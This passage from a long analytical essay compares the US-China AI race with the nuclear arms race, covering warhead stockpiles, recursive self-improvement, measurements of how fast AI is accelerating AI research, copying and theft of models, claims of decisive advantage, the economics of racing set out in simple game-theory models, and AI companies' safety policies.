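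China's arsenal has changed the most. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates it at about 620 warheads. The Pentagon put it in the low 200s in 2020 and above 600 in 2024, a rise of about 100 a year, but then reported slower production. SIPRI's estimate grew by only about 20 during 2025. The Pentagon still expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would require China to add about 95 a year from the current level. It has stopped repeating an earlier projection of 1,500 by 2035, and even that would be less than half the present US stockpile. Earlier American forecasts also give some reason for caution. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but the actual number that year was probably under 250.

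Some US officials say China wants to match or overtake the United States, but the evidence so far fits somewhat better with the more modest aim of being able to retaliate. China has built three fields with room for up to 320 missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists. An attacker sending two warheads at every silo would need 640, even if some silos were empty. American land-based missiles now carry 400. Kristensen and Korda also doubt that China has put MIRVs, which would be very useful for a first strike, in these fields. Still, missiles bought for retaliation can later serve other purposes, and China has explained very little about its plans.

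New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on February 5, 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump instead called for a better treaty, and his officials insisted that it include China, which refused. An American arms control official called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate", according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections*. In late September the Kremlin complained that talks on a replacement should already have begun, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). On November 19 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping declared in Shenzhen that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised dialogue about nuclear risks but set no timetable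 and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Both countries could expand their deployed arsenals quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that loading every available warhead could nearly double them. American bombers could be loaded within days or weeks, and submarines could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads over many months. A maximum build-up is unlikely, partly because planners would lose flexibility if every missile were full. The Trump administration is nevertheless reviewing its nuclear programme, and a larger and more varied arsenal is among the options.

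American missile defence gives rivals another reason to add warheads. In January 2025 Trump ordered a shield, later called Golden Dome, against missile attacks of every kind. Its first stage, due by 2028, is meant only to stop an attack on American leaders or a limited strike by a country such as North Korea. The programme's head estimates that it will cost $185 billion through 2035, whereas the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system that fully met Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* argues that the shield will not be able to stop a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future.

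Even a weak missile shield can provoke a response. War on the Rocks' *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* argues that rivals plan against what a defence might become, and that adding warheads is the simplest way to beat it. The pressure to add them would be greatest for countries with small arsenals. If a tenth of Russia's 1,796 deployed long-range warheads survived a first strike and a future shield could stop 50 of them, about 130 would still get through. If a tenth of China's 620 warheads survived, and all of those could reach the United States, only about 12 would get through the same shield. China therefore has much more to gain than Russia from a few hundred extra warheads.

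Even so, the incentive to accumulate warheads may have faded. The American and Russian stockpiles are each about an eighth of their peak size or less. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and American inspectors had not visited since 2020. The State Department still found no large-scale Russian activity above the treaty's limits, though it said Russia may have exceeded them slightly in 2024. The war in Ukraine and industrial problems may have held Russia back, so indifference to warhead numbers may not fully explain its restraint.

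The pace of new weapons programmes also suggests less urgency than in the early Cold War. The US Air Force began developing Minuteman in 1958 and had the first missiles on alert in 1962. Its replacement, Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81 percent over budget, and the current Minutemen will stay in service until at least 2050. Russia's new heavy missile, Sarmat, is more than eight years behind schedule. But incompetence can cause delays as easily as a lack of urgency can. A rush to load stored warheads onto existing missiles would be clearer evidence of urgency, because neither country would have to wait for a new missile.

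## What a lead in AI is worth and how long it lasts

Extra warheads soon added little to what a nuclear arsenal could destroy, because planners ran out of large cities to target. AI has no such fixed set of uses. A company with a good translation model gains little from slightly better translation, but a more capable model might also design a chip or find security flaws in a bank's software. So although the gains from any single use level off, AI as a whole may keep becoming more useful until it can do everything people want done.

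The value of military AI also depends more on what the rival has than the value of nuclear weapons does. A warhead does the same damage to a city however many warheads the victim owns, which is why Waltz thought comparing two secure arsenals was pointless. Whether a cyberattack succeeds depends on how good the defender's software is, so a country that stops improving will gradually lose the ability to break into a rival's networks and to protect its own. The political scientist James Fearon discusses this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. He thinks a country that could find every flaw in its own systems while disabling its enemy's communications would gain a great deal in a conventional war, at least for a while. If both sides could do this, he finds the net effect unclear.

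AI may also speed up its own development. AI systems already write code and run experiments for the companies that build them. In *recursive self-improvement*, AI helps build better AI, which then helps more with the next version. Nuclear weapons cannot be used to design better ones.

### What feedback would do to a lead

A simple growth rule shows how much depends on the strength of this feedback. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let *C* be a developer's capability, and suppose that

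$$\frac{dC}{dt} = aC^p$$

Here *a* is the developer's resources, such as staff and computing power, and *p* is how strongly its current AI helps with further progress. Dividing both sides by *C* gives the developer's percentage growth rate, *aC*^(*p*−1). If *p* is less than one, a more capable developer grows by a smaller percentage, so the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's shrinks. If *p* is one, both grow by the same percentage and the ratio stays the same. If *p* is more than one, the leader grows by a larger percentage and the ratio grows.

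Suppose the leader starts at 2 and the follower at 1, with time in years and *a* at 0.25 for both. After eighteen months:

| *p* | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Ratio if the follower also copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.57 | 1.41 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2.91 | 1.45 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 8.00 | 1.60 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

When *p* is 2, the leader reaches infinity in the formula after two years. A real developer would run short of chips, electricity or time for experiments first.

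Without copying, the follower repeats the leader's path a fixed time later, whatever *p* is. With *p* at 2, it starts two years behind and stays two years behind. But the leader gets much more done in two years than it used to, so a lead that stays the same in months can become far more valuable. Months are also a safer measure than the ratio, because only the ratio depends on the scale researchers choose for capability.

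The last column adds a copying term, *c*(*L* − *F*), to the follower's growth, where *L* and *F* are the leader's and follower's capabilities and *c* is 0.5. The further ahead the leader is, the more there is to copy. With *p* at 0.5 or 1, copying removes most of the lead. With *p* at 2, the ratio of *L* to *F* falls to about 1.8 in the first year, then climbs again once *F* passes *c*/*a*, which is 2 in this example. It climbs because the copying rate is fixed while self-improvement keeps getting faster.

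A leader with more resources can stay ahead without this runaway growth. If *p* is 0.5, the leader's *a* is twice the follower's, and there is no copying, the ratio tends towards 4.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software. The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer set of tasks.

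That is extremely fast, but the growth rule gives steady doubling when *p* is one, and a steady rise in spending could produce the same curve without any feedback. The tasks also have answers that a computer can check, and models did worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

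More direct evidence comes from METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and interviewed about fifteen staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In informal polls, employees said that the latest model made them up to twelve times faster, but METR gave these polls little weight because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same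 amount.

METR's estimate has two other weaknesses. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look faster by comparison. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement more than they would like.

If Anthropic doubled its speed by giving every researcher an AI assistant and then stayed at that speed, *a* would have doubled once and *p* could still be low. Alternatively, each improvement could make the next one come sooner. If the acceleration compounds in this way, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed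 several times during the study.

In its October 2026 report on the Gemini 4 Argon model, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration of AI research overall. According to ixbt.com's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), AI wrote more than 75 percent of the company's working code, but about 88 percent of changes still needed human edits. An internal index of Gemini's abilities had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but this 30 percent increase in pace was not statistically significant. DeepMind attributed Argon's unusually good results to more investment and computing power.

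*Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that at the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the company's chief, said recursive self-improvement was driving its recent gains. His account conflicts with the October report less than it seems to, because an executive would very much welcome a 30 percent faster pace that could still be too small to distinguish from noise. Kavukcuoglu also credited investments Google had made six or seven months earlier, and he did not explain how the self-improvement works. The October report is better evidence because it gives measurements.

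OpenAI's figures show why the overall effect is hard to estimate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) could complete rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. The agents' success rate was 79 percent at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users. Staff who worked on the later stages of training and on safety credited people with all the main ideas behind the company's newest models, according to ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). One researcher on the earlier stage of training said an agent had suggested important ideas.

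The task length at which agents succeed half the time is two to four hours here, far below METR's 27 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such company data that test scores badly exaggerate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. The two measurements cover different models and work, and researchers may give harder tasks to better agents. Still, Naam is probably right that METR's number is a poor guide to how much of a researcher's day AI can take over.

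According to ixbt.com, OpenAI's staff still thought they were better than AI at choosing promising research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One staff member who had worked on the earlier stage of training doubted this would last. Whether it lasts matters for *p*, because faster coding helps less if people still have to decide what is worth trying.

In an earlier METR test, six AI models tried to shorten the training time of a small language model. Volunteers had already cut it from about 45 minutes to under two, and the best two models improved on that by about 1 and 1.5 percent, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports. Newer models might do better, but the volunteers had already found the easy improvements. This is a reason to expect diminishing returns in AI research too, since improvements may become harder to find even as the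 researchers become more capable.

The evidence for some feedback is now strong, but no published measurement shows that *p* is above one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points to another cause of faster progress, the arrival in 2024 of models trained to reason at length before answering.

### How far behind the followers are

A lead among the big American companies can disappear within months. In August 2026 the analysis firm SemiAnalysis dismissed Google's Gemini models and dropped DeepMind from its top tier of AI laboratories. By November Google was back among the leaders, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*. But Google makes its own chips and runs its own data centres, so its recovery is weak evidence of how quickly a poorer follower could catch up.

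The United States' lead over China in AI is short by the standards of the nuclear race, in which the Soviet Union took four years to match the first American bomb. In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. A few months earlier, it had estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of about three months.

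A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a developer three months behind a model with a 27-hour time horizon has a model with a horizon of about 15 hours, and a developer seven months behind has one with a horizon of about 7 hours.

These estimates cover only public models, and AI companies also have stronger ones they have not released. Unreleased models helped raise the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If American companies hold back their best systems for longer than Chinese companies do, the real lag is longer than the lag between public models.

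The gap in computing power looks much bigger. American companies have far more of the most advanced chips, and the US government has restricted their sale to China since 2022. If computing power alone determined progress, China would probably be more than seven months behind. Chinese developers probably make up the difference partly through efficient methods of their own and partly by copying.

### Copying, theft and published research

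One way to copy a leading model is *distillation*. The follower sends the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers, without needing to see inside the leader's model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. A company can block suspicious accounts, but it can't keep its model's answers secret while selling them.

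Distillation works only on models the follower can query, which excludes systems the leader keeps for internal use. It also transfers only capabilities the leader's model already has, so the follower must make any further advances on its own. In the growth rule, the copying term falls to zero as the follower catches up.

A rival could steal an unreleased model too. A model's weights are a computer file, so a rival who copied that file would have the finished model and need only enough computing power to run it. A country with few chips, though, could run far fewer copies than the owner. The stolen model would also fall behind within months unless the rival could improve it or steal a newer one.

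Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote another chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks China might choose this course deliberately. As a "fast follower", it would let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, obtain the results through espionage, and try to make better use of AI in its economy and armed forces. Chinese leaders who thought this way would have little reason to race to AGI, and they would even lose something by sabotaging the American progress they planned to copy.

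Published research also helps followers, and companies have become more careful about it. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted a report to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. OpenAI, by contrast, published measurements of its models' early training. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepted that the measurements would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. He thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

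Easy copying can both weaken and strengthen the incentive to race. It makes second place more valuable, which narrows the gap between *A* and *B* in the RAND model and gives a country less reason to hurry. But it also keeps competitors close, and in Vickers's patent races close competitors make the most effort. The first effect should be stronger if the follower can obtain nearly everything the leader has, and the second if the follower can stay close but has to take the last step itself.

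### The claim that the first to AGI could dominate

A rival could tolerate the advantages discussed so far. The most alarming argument for racing is that AGI would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain the reasoning before criticising it. AGI could do most or all work, and large numbers of AGI systems could greatly speed up science and industry. A country with a far better economy and technology would then end up with far stronger armed forces. Recursive self-improvement supports the argument because it could turn a lead of a few months into a huge one before anyone else caught up.

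An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the winner's advantage as close to unlimited and the loser's position as fatal. It argues that each government would then deploy an AGI it knew to be unsafe, because it feared defeat more than disaster, and calls this the "suicide region". The reasoning is sound if defeat would be that bad, but the article mostly assumes the size of the winner's advantage, which is the point in dispute.

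A decisive advantage is a very demanding standard. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates the claim that an AI that gives such an advantage is possible in principle from the claim that the United States could build one soon enough to justify the effort. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still did not get the governments it wanted. These examples are useful but limited, because American leaders were fighting for modest stakes and limited the force they used, while a government with AGI might lose less by using force or have fewer scruples about it.

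### Fearon's reply

Fearon argues that a country with AGI still couldn't conquer one with a second-strike capability. To remove the threat of retaliation, the country with AGI would need either a *disarming strike*, which destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can fire them, or a nearly perfect defence, and Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to make either possible.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, truck-mounted missiles, bombers and buried stores of weapons at nearly the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work correctly in an operation that nobody could rehearse against the real target. If an attacker had, hypothetically, an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 200 weapons, its chance of destroying them all would be only about 13 percent. Better AI could raise the chance of destroying each weapon, but Fearon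 doubts that it could give a leader a trustworthy estimate of success.

The defender would also respond, and could deploy more decoys, move weapons at random, or disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If a general chooses a route by tossing a coin in private, no AI can predict the choice without information about the toss. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the nuclear powers could even keep their missile submarines in large lakes such as Superior and Baikal.

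Fearon thinks defence is harder still because an attacker can choose how to deliver a bomb. The attacker can use missiles that change course unpredictably, add decoys, or smuggle a small device into a city in advance. Smugglers already move huge quantities of drugs past determined governments. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, at least partly because it worried about American missile defences.

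Fearon's favourite example is North Korea, which has about 7 percent of the US population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, a determined great power could have overrun such a country unless another great power protected it. Now the United States, with thousands more warheads, can neither safely invade North Korea nor make it give up its weapons. If so, an AGI that doubled or tripled the US economy would do little to change that.

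New ideas also take time to become weapons. AGI might design an excellent drone swarm, but a country would still have to build factories, settle disputes between departments and train units to use it. The most important military gains may go to the country that does this best, which might not be the first to develop AGI.

The argument is weakest in assuming that countermeasures will arrive in time. By Lieber and Press's estimate, American submarine-launched missiles became far better at destroying silos after 1985, but defenders had decades to respond. If AI compressed the same change into a year or two, a country might not be able to build new submarines or mobile missiles quickly enough. Fearon accepts that speed would matter, especially in a conventional war. But the attacker would also need new sensors and missiles, and its factories would face similar delays. Software would not face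 those delays, so the most worrying scenario is a sudden attack on an enemy's command system. Fearon answers that isolating these systems more thoroughly would help, and that disabling them would probably gain the attacker only a limited time.

The 13 percent calculation is based on the assumption that each attempt is independent, which favours the defender here. A single flaw in shared software could disable many weapons at once, and extra missiles would not help if they all had the same flaw.

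### What each side has to assume

A decisive advantage requires more than powerful AI. The leader has to stay ahead, which requires AI that greatly speeds up further AI progress, rivals that can copy little, or much greater resources. It then has to turn its lead into working military forces before the rival adapts. Against a nuclear power, it must also remove the threat of retaliation or get around it, for instance by manipulating the rival's leaders or population. Fearon considers persuasion on that scale fanciful and expects AI propaganda mostly to make people trust each other less.

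Fearon's argument holds only if the threatened country has nuclear forces that can survive an attack, time to repair any weakness, and leaders willing to risk nuclear war. It therefore applies much better to China, Russia and the United States than to the many countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally. It also applies mainly to vital interests. A Chinese government would plausibly risk nuclear war to avoid being overthrown, but hardly to keep its share of a foreign market. Fearon grants that early users of AI might seize or hold disputed territory, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones.

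A lead can therefore be worth a lot without being decisive. A state would have good reasons to hurry if a lead brought control of a disputed island, a lasting advantage in cyberwarfare, or faster economic growth. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AGI would let one country dominate the rest, and they note that losing is much less frightening without such dominance. The losers might catch up, and together they would be too strong for the winner to control. Finishing first would still be better than finishing second, but by considerably less.

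Governments may believe that AGI would give a decisive advantage whether or not it would. Mueller argues that stability depends mainly on what leaders believe about AGI. A government that thinks its rival is months from unstoppable power might attack the rival's data centres, even if Fearon's arguments are correct. The race incentive also depends on how much an actor expects a lead to be worth. Compton hurried in 1942 because of a German bomb programme that barely existed. If American leaders come to believe that the first AGI will decide who runs the world, they will have an enormous incentive to race for as long as they believe it. China's leaders will then have to decide how to respond to the American effort, whether or not they share that belief.

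## Who pays for the race: government budgets and commercial revenue

Revenue is a more ordinary reason for a company to hurry than the hope of dominance, and it applies just as strongly to an executive who thinks AGI is decades away.

A nuclear warhead's owner has to pay for as long as the warhead exists to guard it, replace the parts that decay, and keep a submarine, missile or bomber ready to carry it. The Congressional Budget Office (2025) put planned US nuclear budgets for 2025 to 2034 at $817 billion, before allowing for overruns. Operating and supporting the forces accounts for $357 billion, and the rest is for modernising them. This spending brings in no sales revenue. The government was also the only customer for what the Manhattan Project made, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*.

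Cost restrained the Cold War build-up less than it might have, because the officers who asked for warheads did not pay for them. Schwartz (1998) found in *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal* that most of the money went on bombers, missiles and other systems for delivering and controlling the weapons. About 7 percent went on the explosives, and a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, paid for nearly all of that. Schwartz calls warheads "free goods" for the armed services. In the mid-1950s General James Gavin, the army's head of research, asked for 151,000 warheads for the army alone, more than twice as many as the United States built in the whole Cold War.

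An AI company pays to train a model and then sells access to it. Google's cloud business, which rents out computing power and AI models, took in $20 billion in the first quarter of 2026, 63 percent more than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Skyrocketing component prices push Big Tech capex to record $725 billion* (2026). The United States still relies on warheads from the 1980s, but a two-year-old AI model has few customers left because competitors sell better ones. AI companies therefore have to keep developing better models to maintain the revenue that funds their work.

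### When revenue tips the balance

Abraham and colleagues include this in their RAND model by letting the two countries play repeatedly. In each round, each country chooses the baseline pace or the faster one. With probability *p*, AGI does not arrive, each country collects an *interim return* (what it earns from partial progress), and they play again. Otherwise AGI arrives, the countries receive the payoffs of the one-round game, and the contest ends.

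Suppose each country picks a pace and keeps to it. Let *u* be its expected payoff when AGI arrives and *v* its interim return in each round without AGI. The total value *q* of that choice satisfies

$$q = (1-p)u + p(v + q)$$

because a round without AGI yields *v* and leaves the country where it started. Solving for *q* gives

$$q = u + \frac{p}{1-p}\,v$$

The fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) is the average number of rounds before AGI arrives. When *p* is 0.8, it is four.

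Now suppose the rival holds back. A country that also holds back gets 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* in the end and *C* in each round until then. If it accelerates, it gets (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* in the end and *F* in each round. Holding back is better when

$$0.5A + 0.5B + \frac{p}{1-p}\,C \;>\; (1-x)A + xB - c + \frac{p}{1-p}\,F$$

Moving the *A*, *B* and *c* terms to one side and multiplying by (1 − *p*)/*p* gives the condition for mutual restraint to hold:

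$$\frac{1-p}{p}\Big[(0.5-x)(A-B) - c\Big] < C - F$$

The bracket is the net gain from accelerating in the one-round game, and the fraction in front spreads that gain over the expected wait. The right side is how much more a developer earns in each round by holding back than by accelerating. It is negative if the faster developer sells more.

Two invented cases show what the right side can do. In both, *x* is 0.3, *c* is 10 and *p* is 0.8.

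| | A product that sells | A programme that only costs money |
|---|---|---|
| Value of first and second place (*A*, *B*) | 70, 50 | 100, 20 |
| Return per round from holding back (*C*) | 3 | −3 |
| Return per round from accelerating (*F*) | 5 | −5 |
| Total value of holding back | 72 | 48 |
| Total value of accelerating alone | 74 | 46 |

In the one-round game, the small prize favoured restraint by 60 to 54, but four rounds of extra sales make acceleration the better choice. The large prize favoured acceleration by 66 to 60, but four rounds of extra bills make restraint the better choice. Even with no strategic prize, when *A* and *B* are equal, accelerating is better if it earns more than 2.5 extra per round.

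The further away AGI is, the less extra revenue is needed per round. In the small-prize case, about 0.3 per round is enough if the average wait is nineteen rounds instead of four, because revenue accumulates every round while the danger comes only once, at the end.

This result depends on *p* being the same at either pace. If accelerating brought AGI sooner, it would also shorten the period of sales. For example, if it reduced the average wait from four rounds to three, the total for accelerating in the first column would drop from 74 to 69, and restraint would again be the better choice.

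Countries that can respond to each other have another reason for restraint. Abraham and colleagues consider an agreement under which both hold back until either accelerates, after which both accelerate. Let *D* be the interim return when both are racing, and suppose it is 2 because the rivals compete away some of their profits. In the first column, breaking the agreement is then worth 0.2 × 54 + 0.8 × (5 + 50 + 4 × 2), or 61.2, against 72 for keeping it. When the expected wait is long, the agreement survives mainly if *C* is larger than *D*, which could well be true for two firms spending heavily to win the same customers.

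### Comparing the bills

The sums differ enormously, but each covers a different set of costs. The conversions to 2026 dollars and most of the GDP shares are approximate.

| Effort | Cost in 2026 dollars | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | $33 billion in total | 0.4% in the peak year |
| US strategic forces, 1962 | $100 billion | 1.8% |
| All US nuclear weapons spending, 1940–1996 | $200 billion a year on average | 2% |
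| Planned US nuclear forces, 2025–2034 | $88 billion a year on average | 0.3% |
| Capital spending by five US technology companies, 2026 | Up to $828 billion | 2.6% |

The Manhattan Project figure covers research, factories and the first bombs. It leaves out the B-29 bombers that dropped them, which cost more than the bombs did.

The 1962 figure, from *Are Nuclear Weapons Getting a Smaller Slice of the U.S. Budget Pie?*, is close to the Cold War peak for long-range forces. It was $10.6 billion at the time, or 22 percent of the defence budget, and excludes warheads and battlefield weapons. Schwartz's long-run average is broader. It includes warheads, delivery systems, command networks and defences against nuclear attack. Schwartz also assumes that 15 percent of spending on general-purpose forces was for nuclear missions, and calls that share the biggest unknown in the study. Raising it to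 20 percent would add $400 billion, in 1996 dollars, to a total of $5.5 trillion.

The Congressional Budget Office estimates that current nuclear plans will cost $946 billion over ten years, including an allowance for the usual overruns. The estimate excludes the cleanup of old weapons factories and predates much of the increase in the Sentinel missile's cost.

The AI figure comes from *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which adds up the 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX. It covers chips, data centres and other long-lived equipment, but not researchers' salaries or electricity. Not all of the money is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses and SpaceX builds rockets. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in capital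 spending, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Higher prices for memory chips and other components, due in large part to the AI boom, also inflate the total. Microsoft told investors that these increases accounted for $25 billion of its budget.

Even after a generous deduction for all this, the companies' spending is huge. At $828 billion a year, they spend the whole cost of the Manhattan Project about every two weeks. AI and nuclear spending are closer as a share of the economy. The Cold War nuclear programme took about 2 percent of American output on average for more than half a century, and AI spending has been at that level for a year or two.

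### How much of it is due to rivals

The race incentive accounts for only the part of this effort that companies would not make without competitors, and the RAND condition does not separate that part from the rest.

Investors often describe the spending as a race. In *AI race sends Big Tech's capital spending to stratospheric high*, Day and Bang (2026) quote the analyst Gil Luria, who thinks the four biggest spenders expect the winner to take all or most of the market and that "none of them is willing to lose." Abraham and colleagues mention that Google co-founder Sergey Brin has urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI.

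But the companies also have customers waiting. In the spring of 2026, Google's cloud business had $460 billion of signed contracts still to fulfil, Amazon's had $364 billion and Microsoft's had $625 billion. Microsoft expected to be short of computing capacity until at least the end of the year. A monopolist with orders like these would also build data centres, though it might build more slowly and charge more. In Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026), the finance professor Jessica Wachter points to the fast-growing revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic as proof that people will pay for AI.

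Part of that demand exists only because AI developers are racing each other. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from the companies in the table, partly to keep up with each other. A single contract with Anthropic was about to add another $100 billion to Amazon's backlog.

Google's behaviour in 2022 and 2023 is probably the nearest thing to an experiment on how a rival affects a company's decision to release AI. Google researchers had published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and by 2021 the company had demonstrated a capable chatbot but not released it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and about ten weeks later Google announced a competitor, Bard. Google's technology had hardly changed in that time, which suggests that the rival product strongly influenced its decision. However, ChatGPT also showed Google how many people wanted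 a chatbot, so the effect of rivalry is hard to separate from the effect of demand.

Rising budgets are weaker evidence. By Fitzgerald's count, the planned 2026 spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft rose from at least $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October. The companies could have been reacting to each other, to the same customers or to the same chip prices. Smith raised the same difficulty about the defence budgets of rival states.

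Nobody has a good estimate of how much of the $828 billion is due to rivalry. If the share is more than about 11 percent, these five companies spend more on racing than the United States plans to spend on its entire nuclear force in an average year. Google's haste in early 2023 suggests that the share is probably higher than that.

Commercial funding can also shrink. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta generated $498 billion in cash from all their operations in the first nine months of 2026 and made $496.7 billion in capital investments, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). A year earlier, they had $144 billion left after capital spending. On October 30, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of worries about this spending. If revenue disappoints, lenders and shareholders can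 force a slowdown even if every rival remains. The Soviet government did not answer to lenders or shareholders, and it kept buying warheads through years of poor growth.

### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Competition can also change how carefully a company works. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote a chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that commercial rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. Several commitments in the companies' own safety policies depend on what other developers do, which gives his argument some support.

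OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards a model needs before release. When the company revised it in April 2025, it added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to stay more protective than the other developer.

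Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 already had a similar clause. If a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without adequate protection, Anthropic wrote, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small." Anthropic also committed to pressing the US government for regulation if it did so.

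In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its earlier promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic explained in the policy that if a careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace."

These passages are good evidence that the companies expect pressure from rivals, since a firm indifferent to its competitors would have no use for them. They are weaker evidence that safety is lower in practice, because a company can keep such a clause for years without using it. A company may also have a non-commercial reason for the clause, because holding back prevents less harm once another developer has released a dangerous system. The same thing happens in the RAND model, where the shared danger *c*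 drops out of a country's decision when its rival is already accelerating. But a company cannot easily judge its competitors' safeguards impartially when a product launch depends on the answer.

### Whether governments are racing

American policy has used the language of a race since early 2025. That January, Donald Trump ordered officials to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." His July action plan, *Winning the Race*, opens by saying that the United States is in a race for such dominance. In a November order, he launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science using the government's laboratories and data, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project.

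In the 1940s the government paid for the nuclear weapons factories and owned what they produced. Private companies now pay for most of the AI data centres, while the government helps them with permits, contracts and trade policy.

The Trump administration's handling of chip exports is also hard to reconcile with an all-out race. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from selling China a chip designed to comply with earlier restrictions. It reversed that decision in July, and in December Trump agreed to allow sales of a more powerful one. Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) describes these as repeated reversals. Supporters of the sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which would be a way of competing. Still, a government that thought AGI was close and would be decisive would be very unlikely to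 sell its rival the chips to build it.

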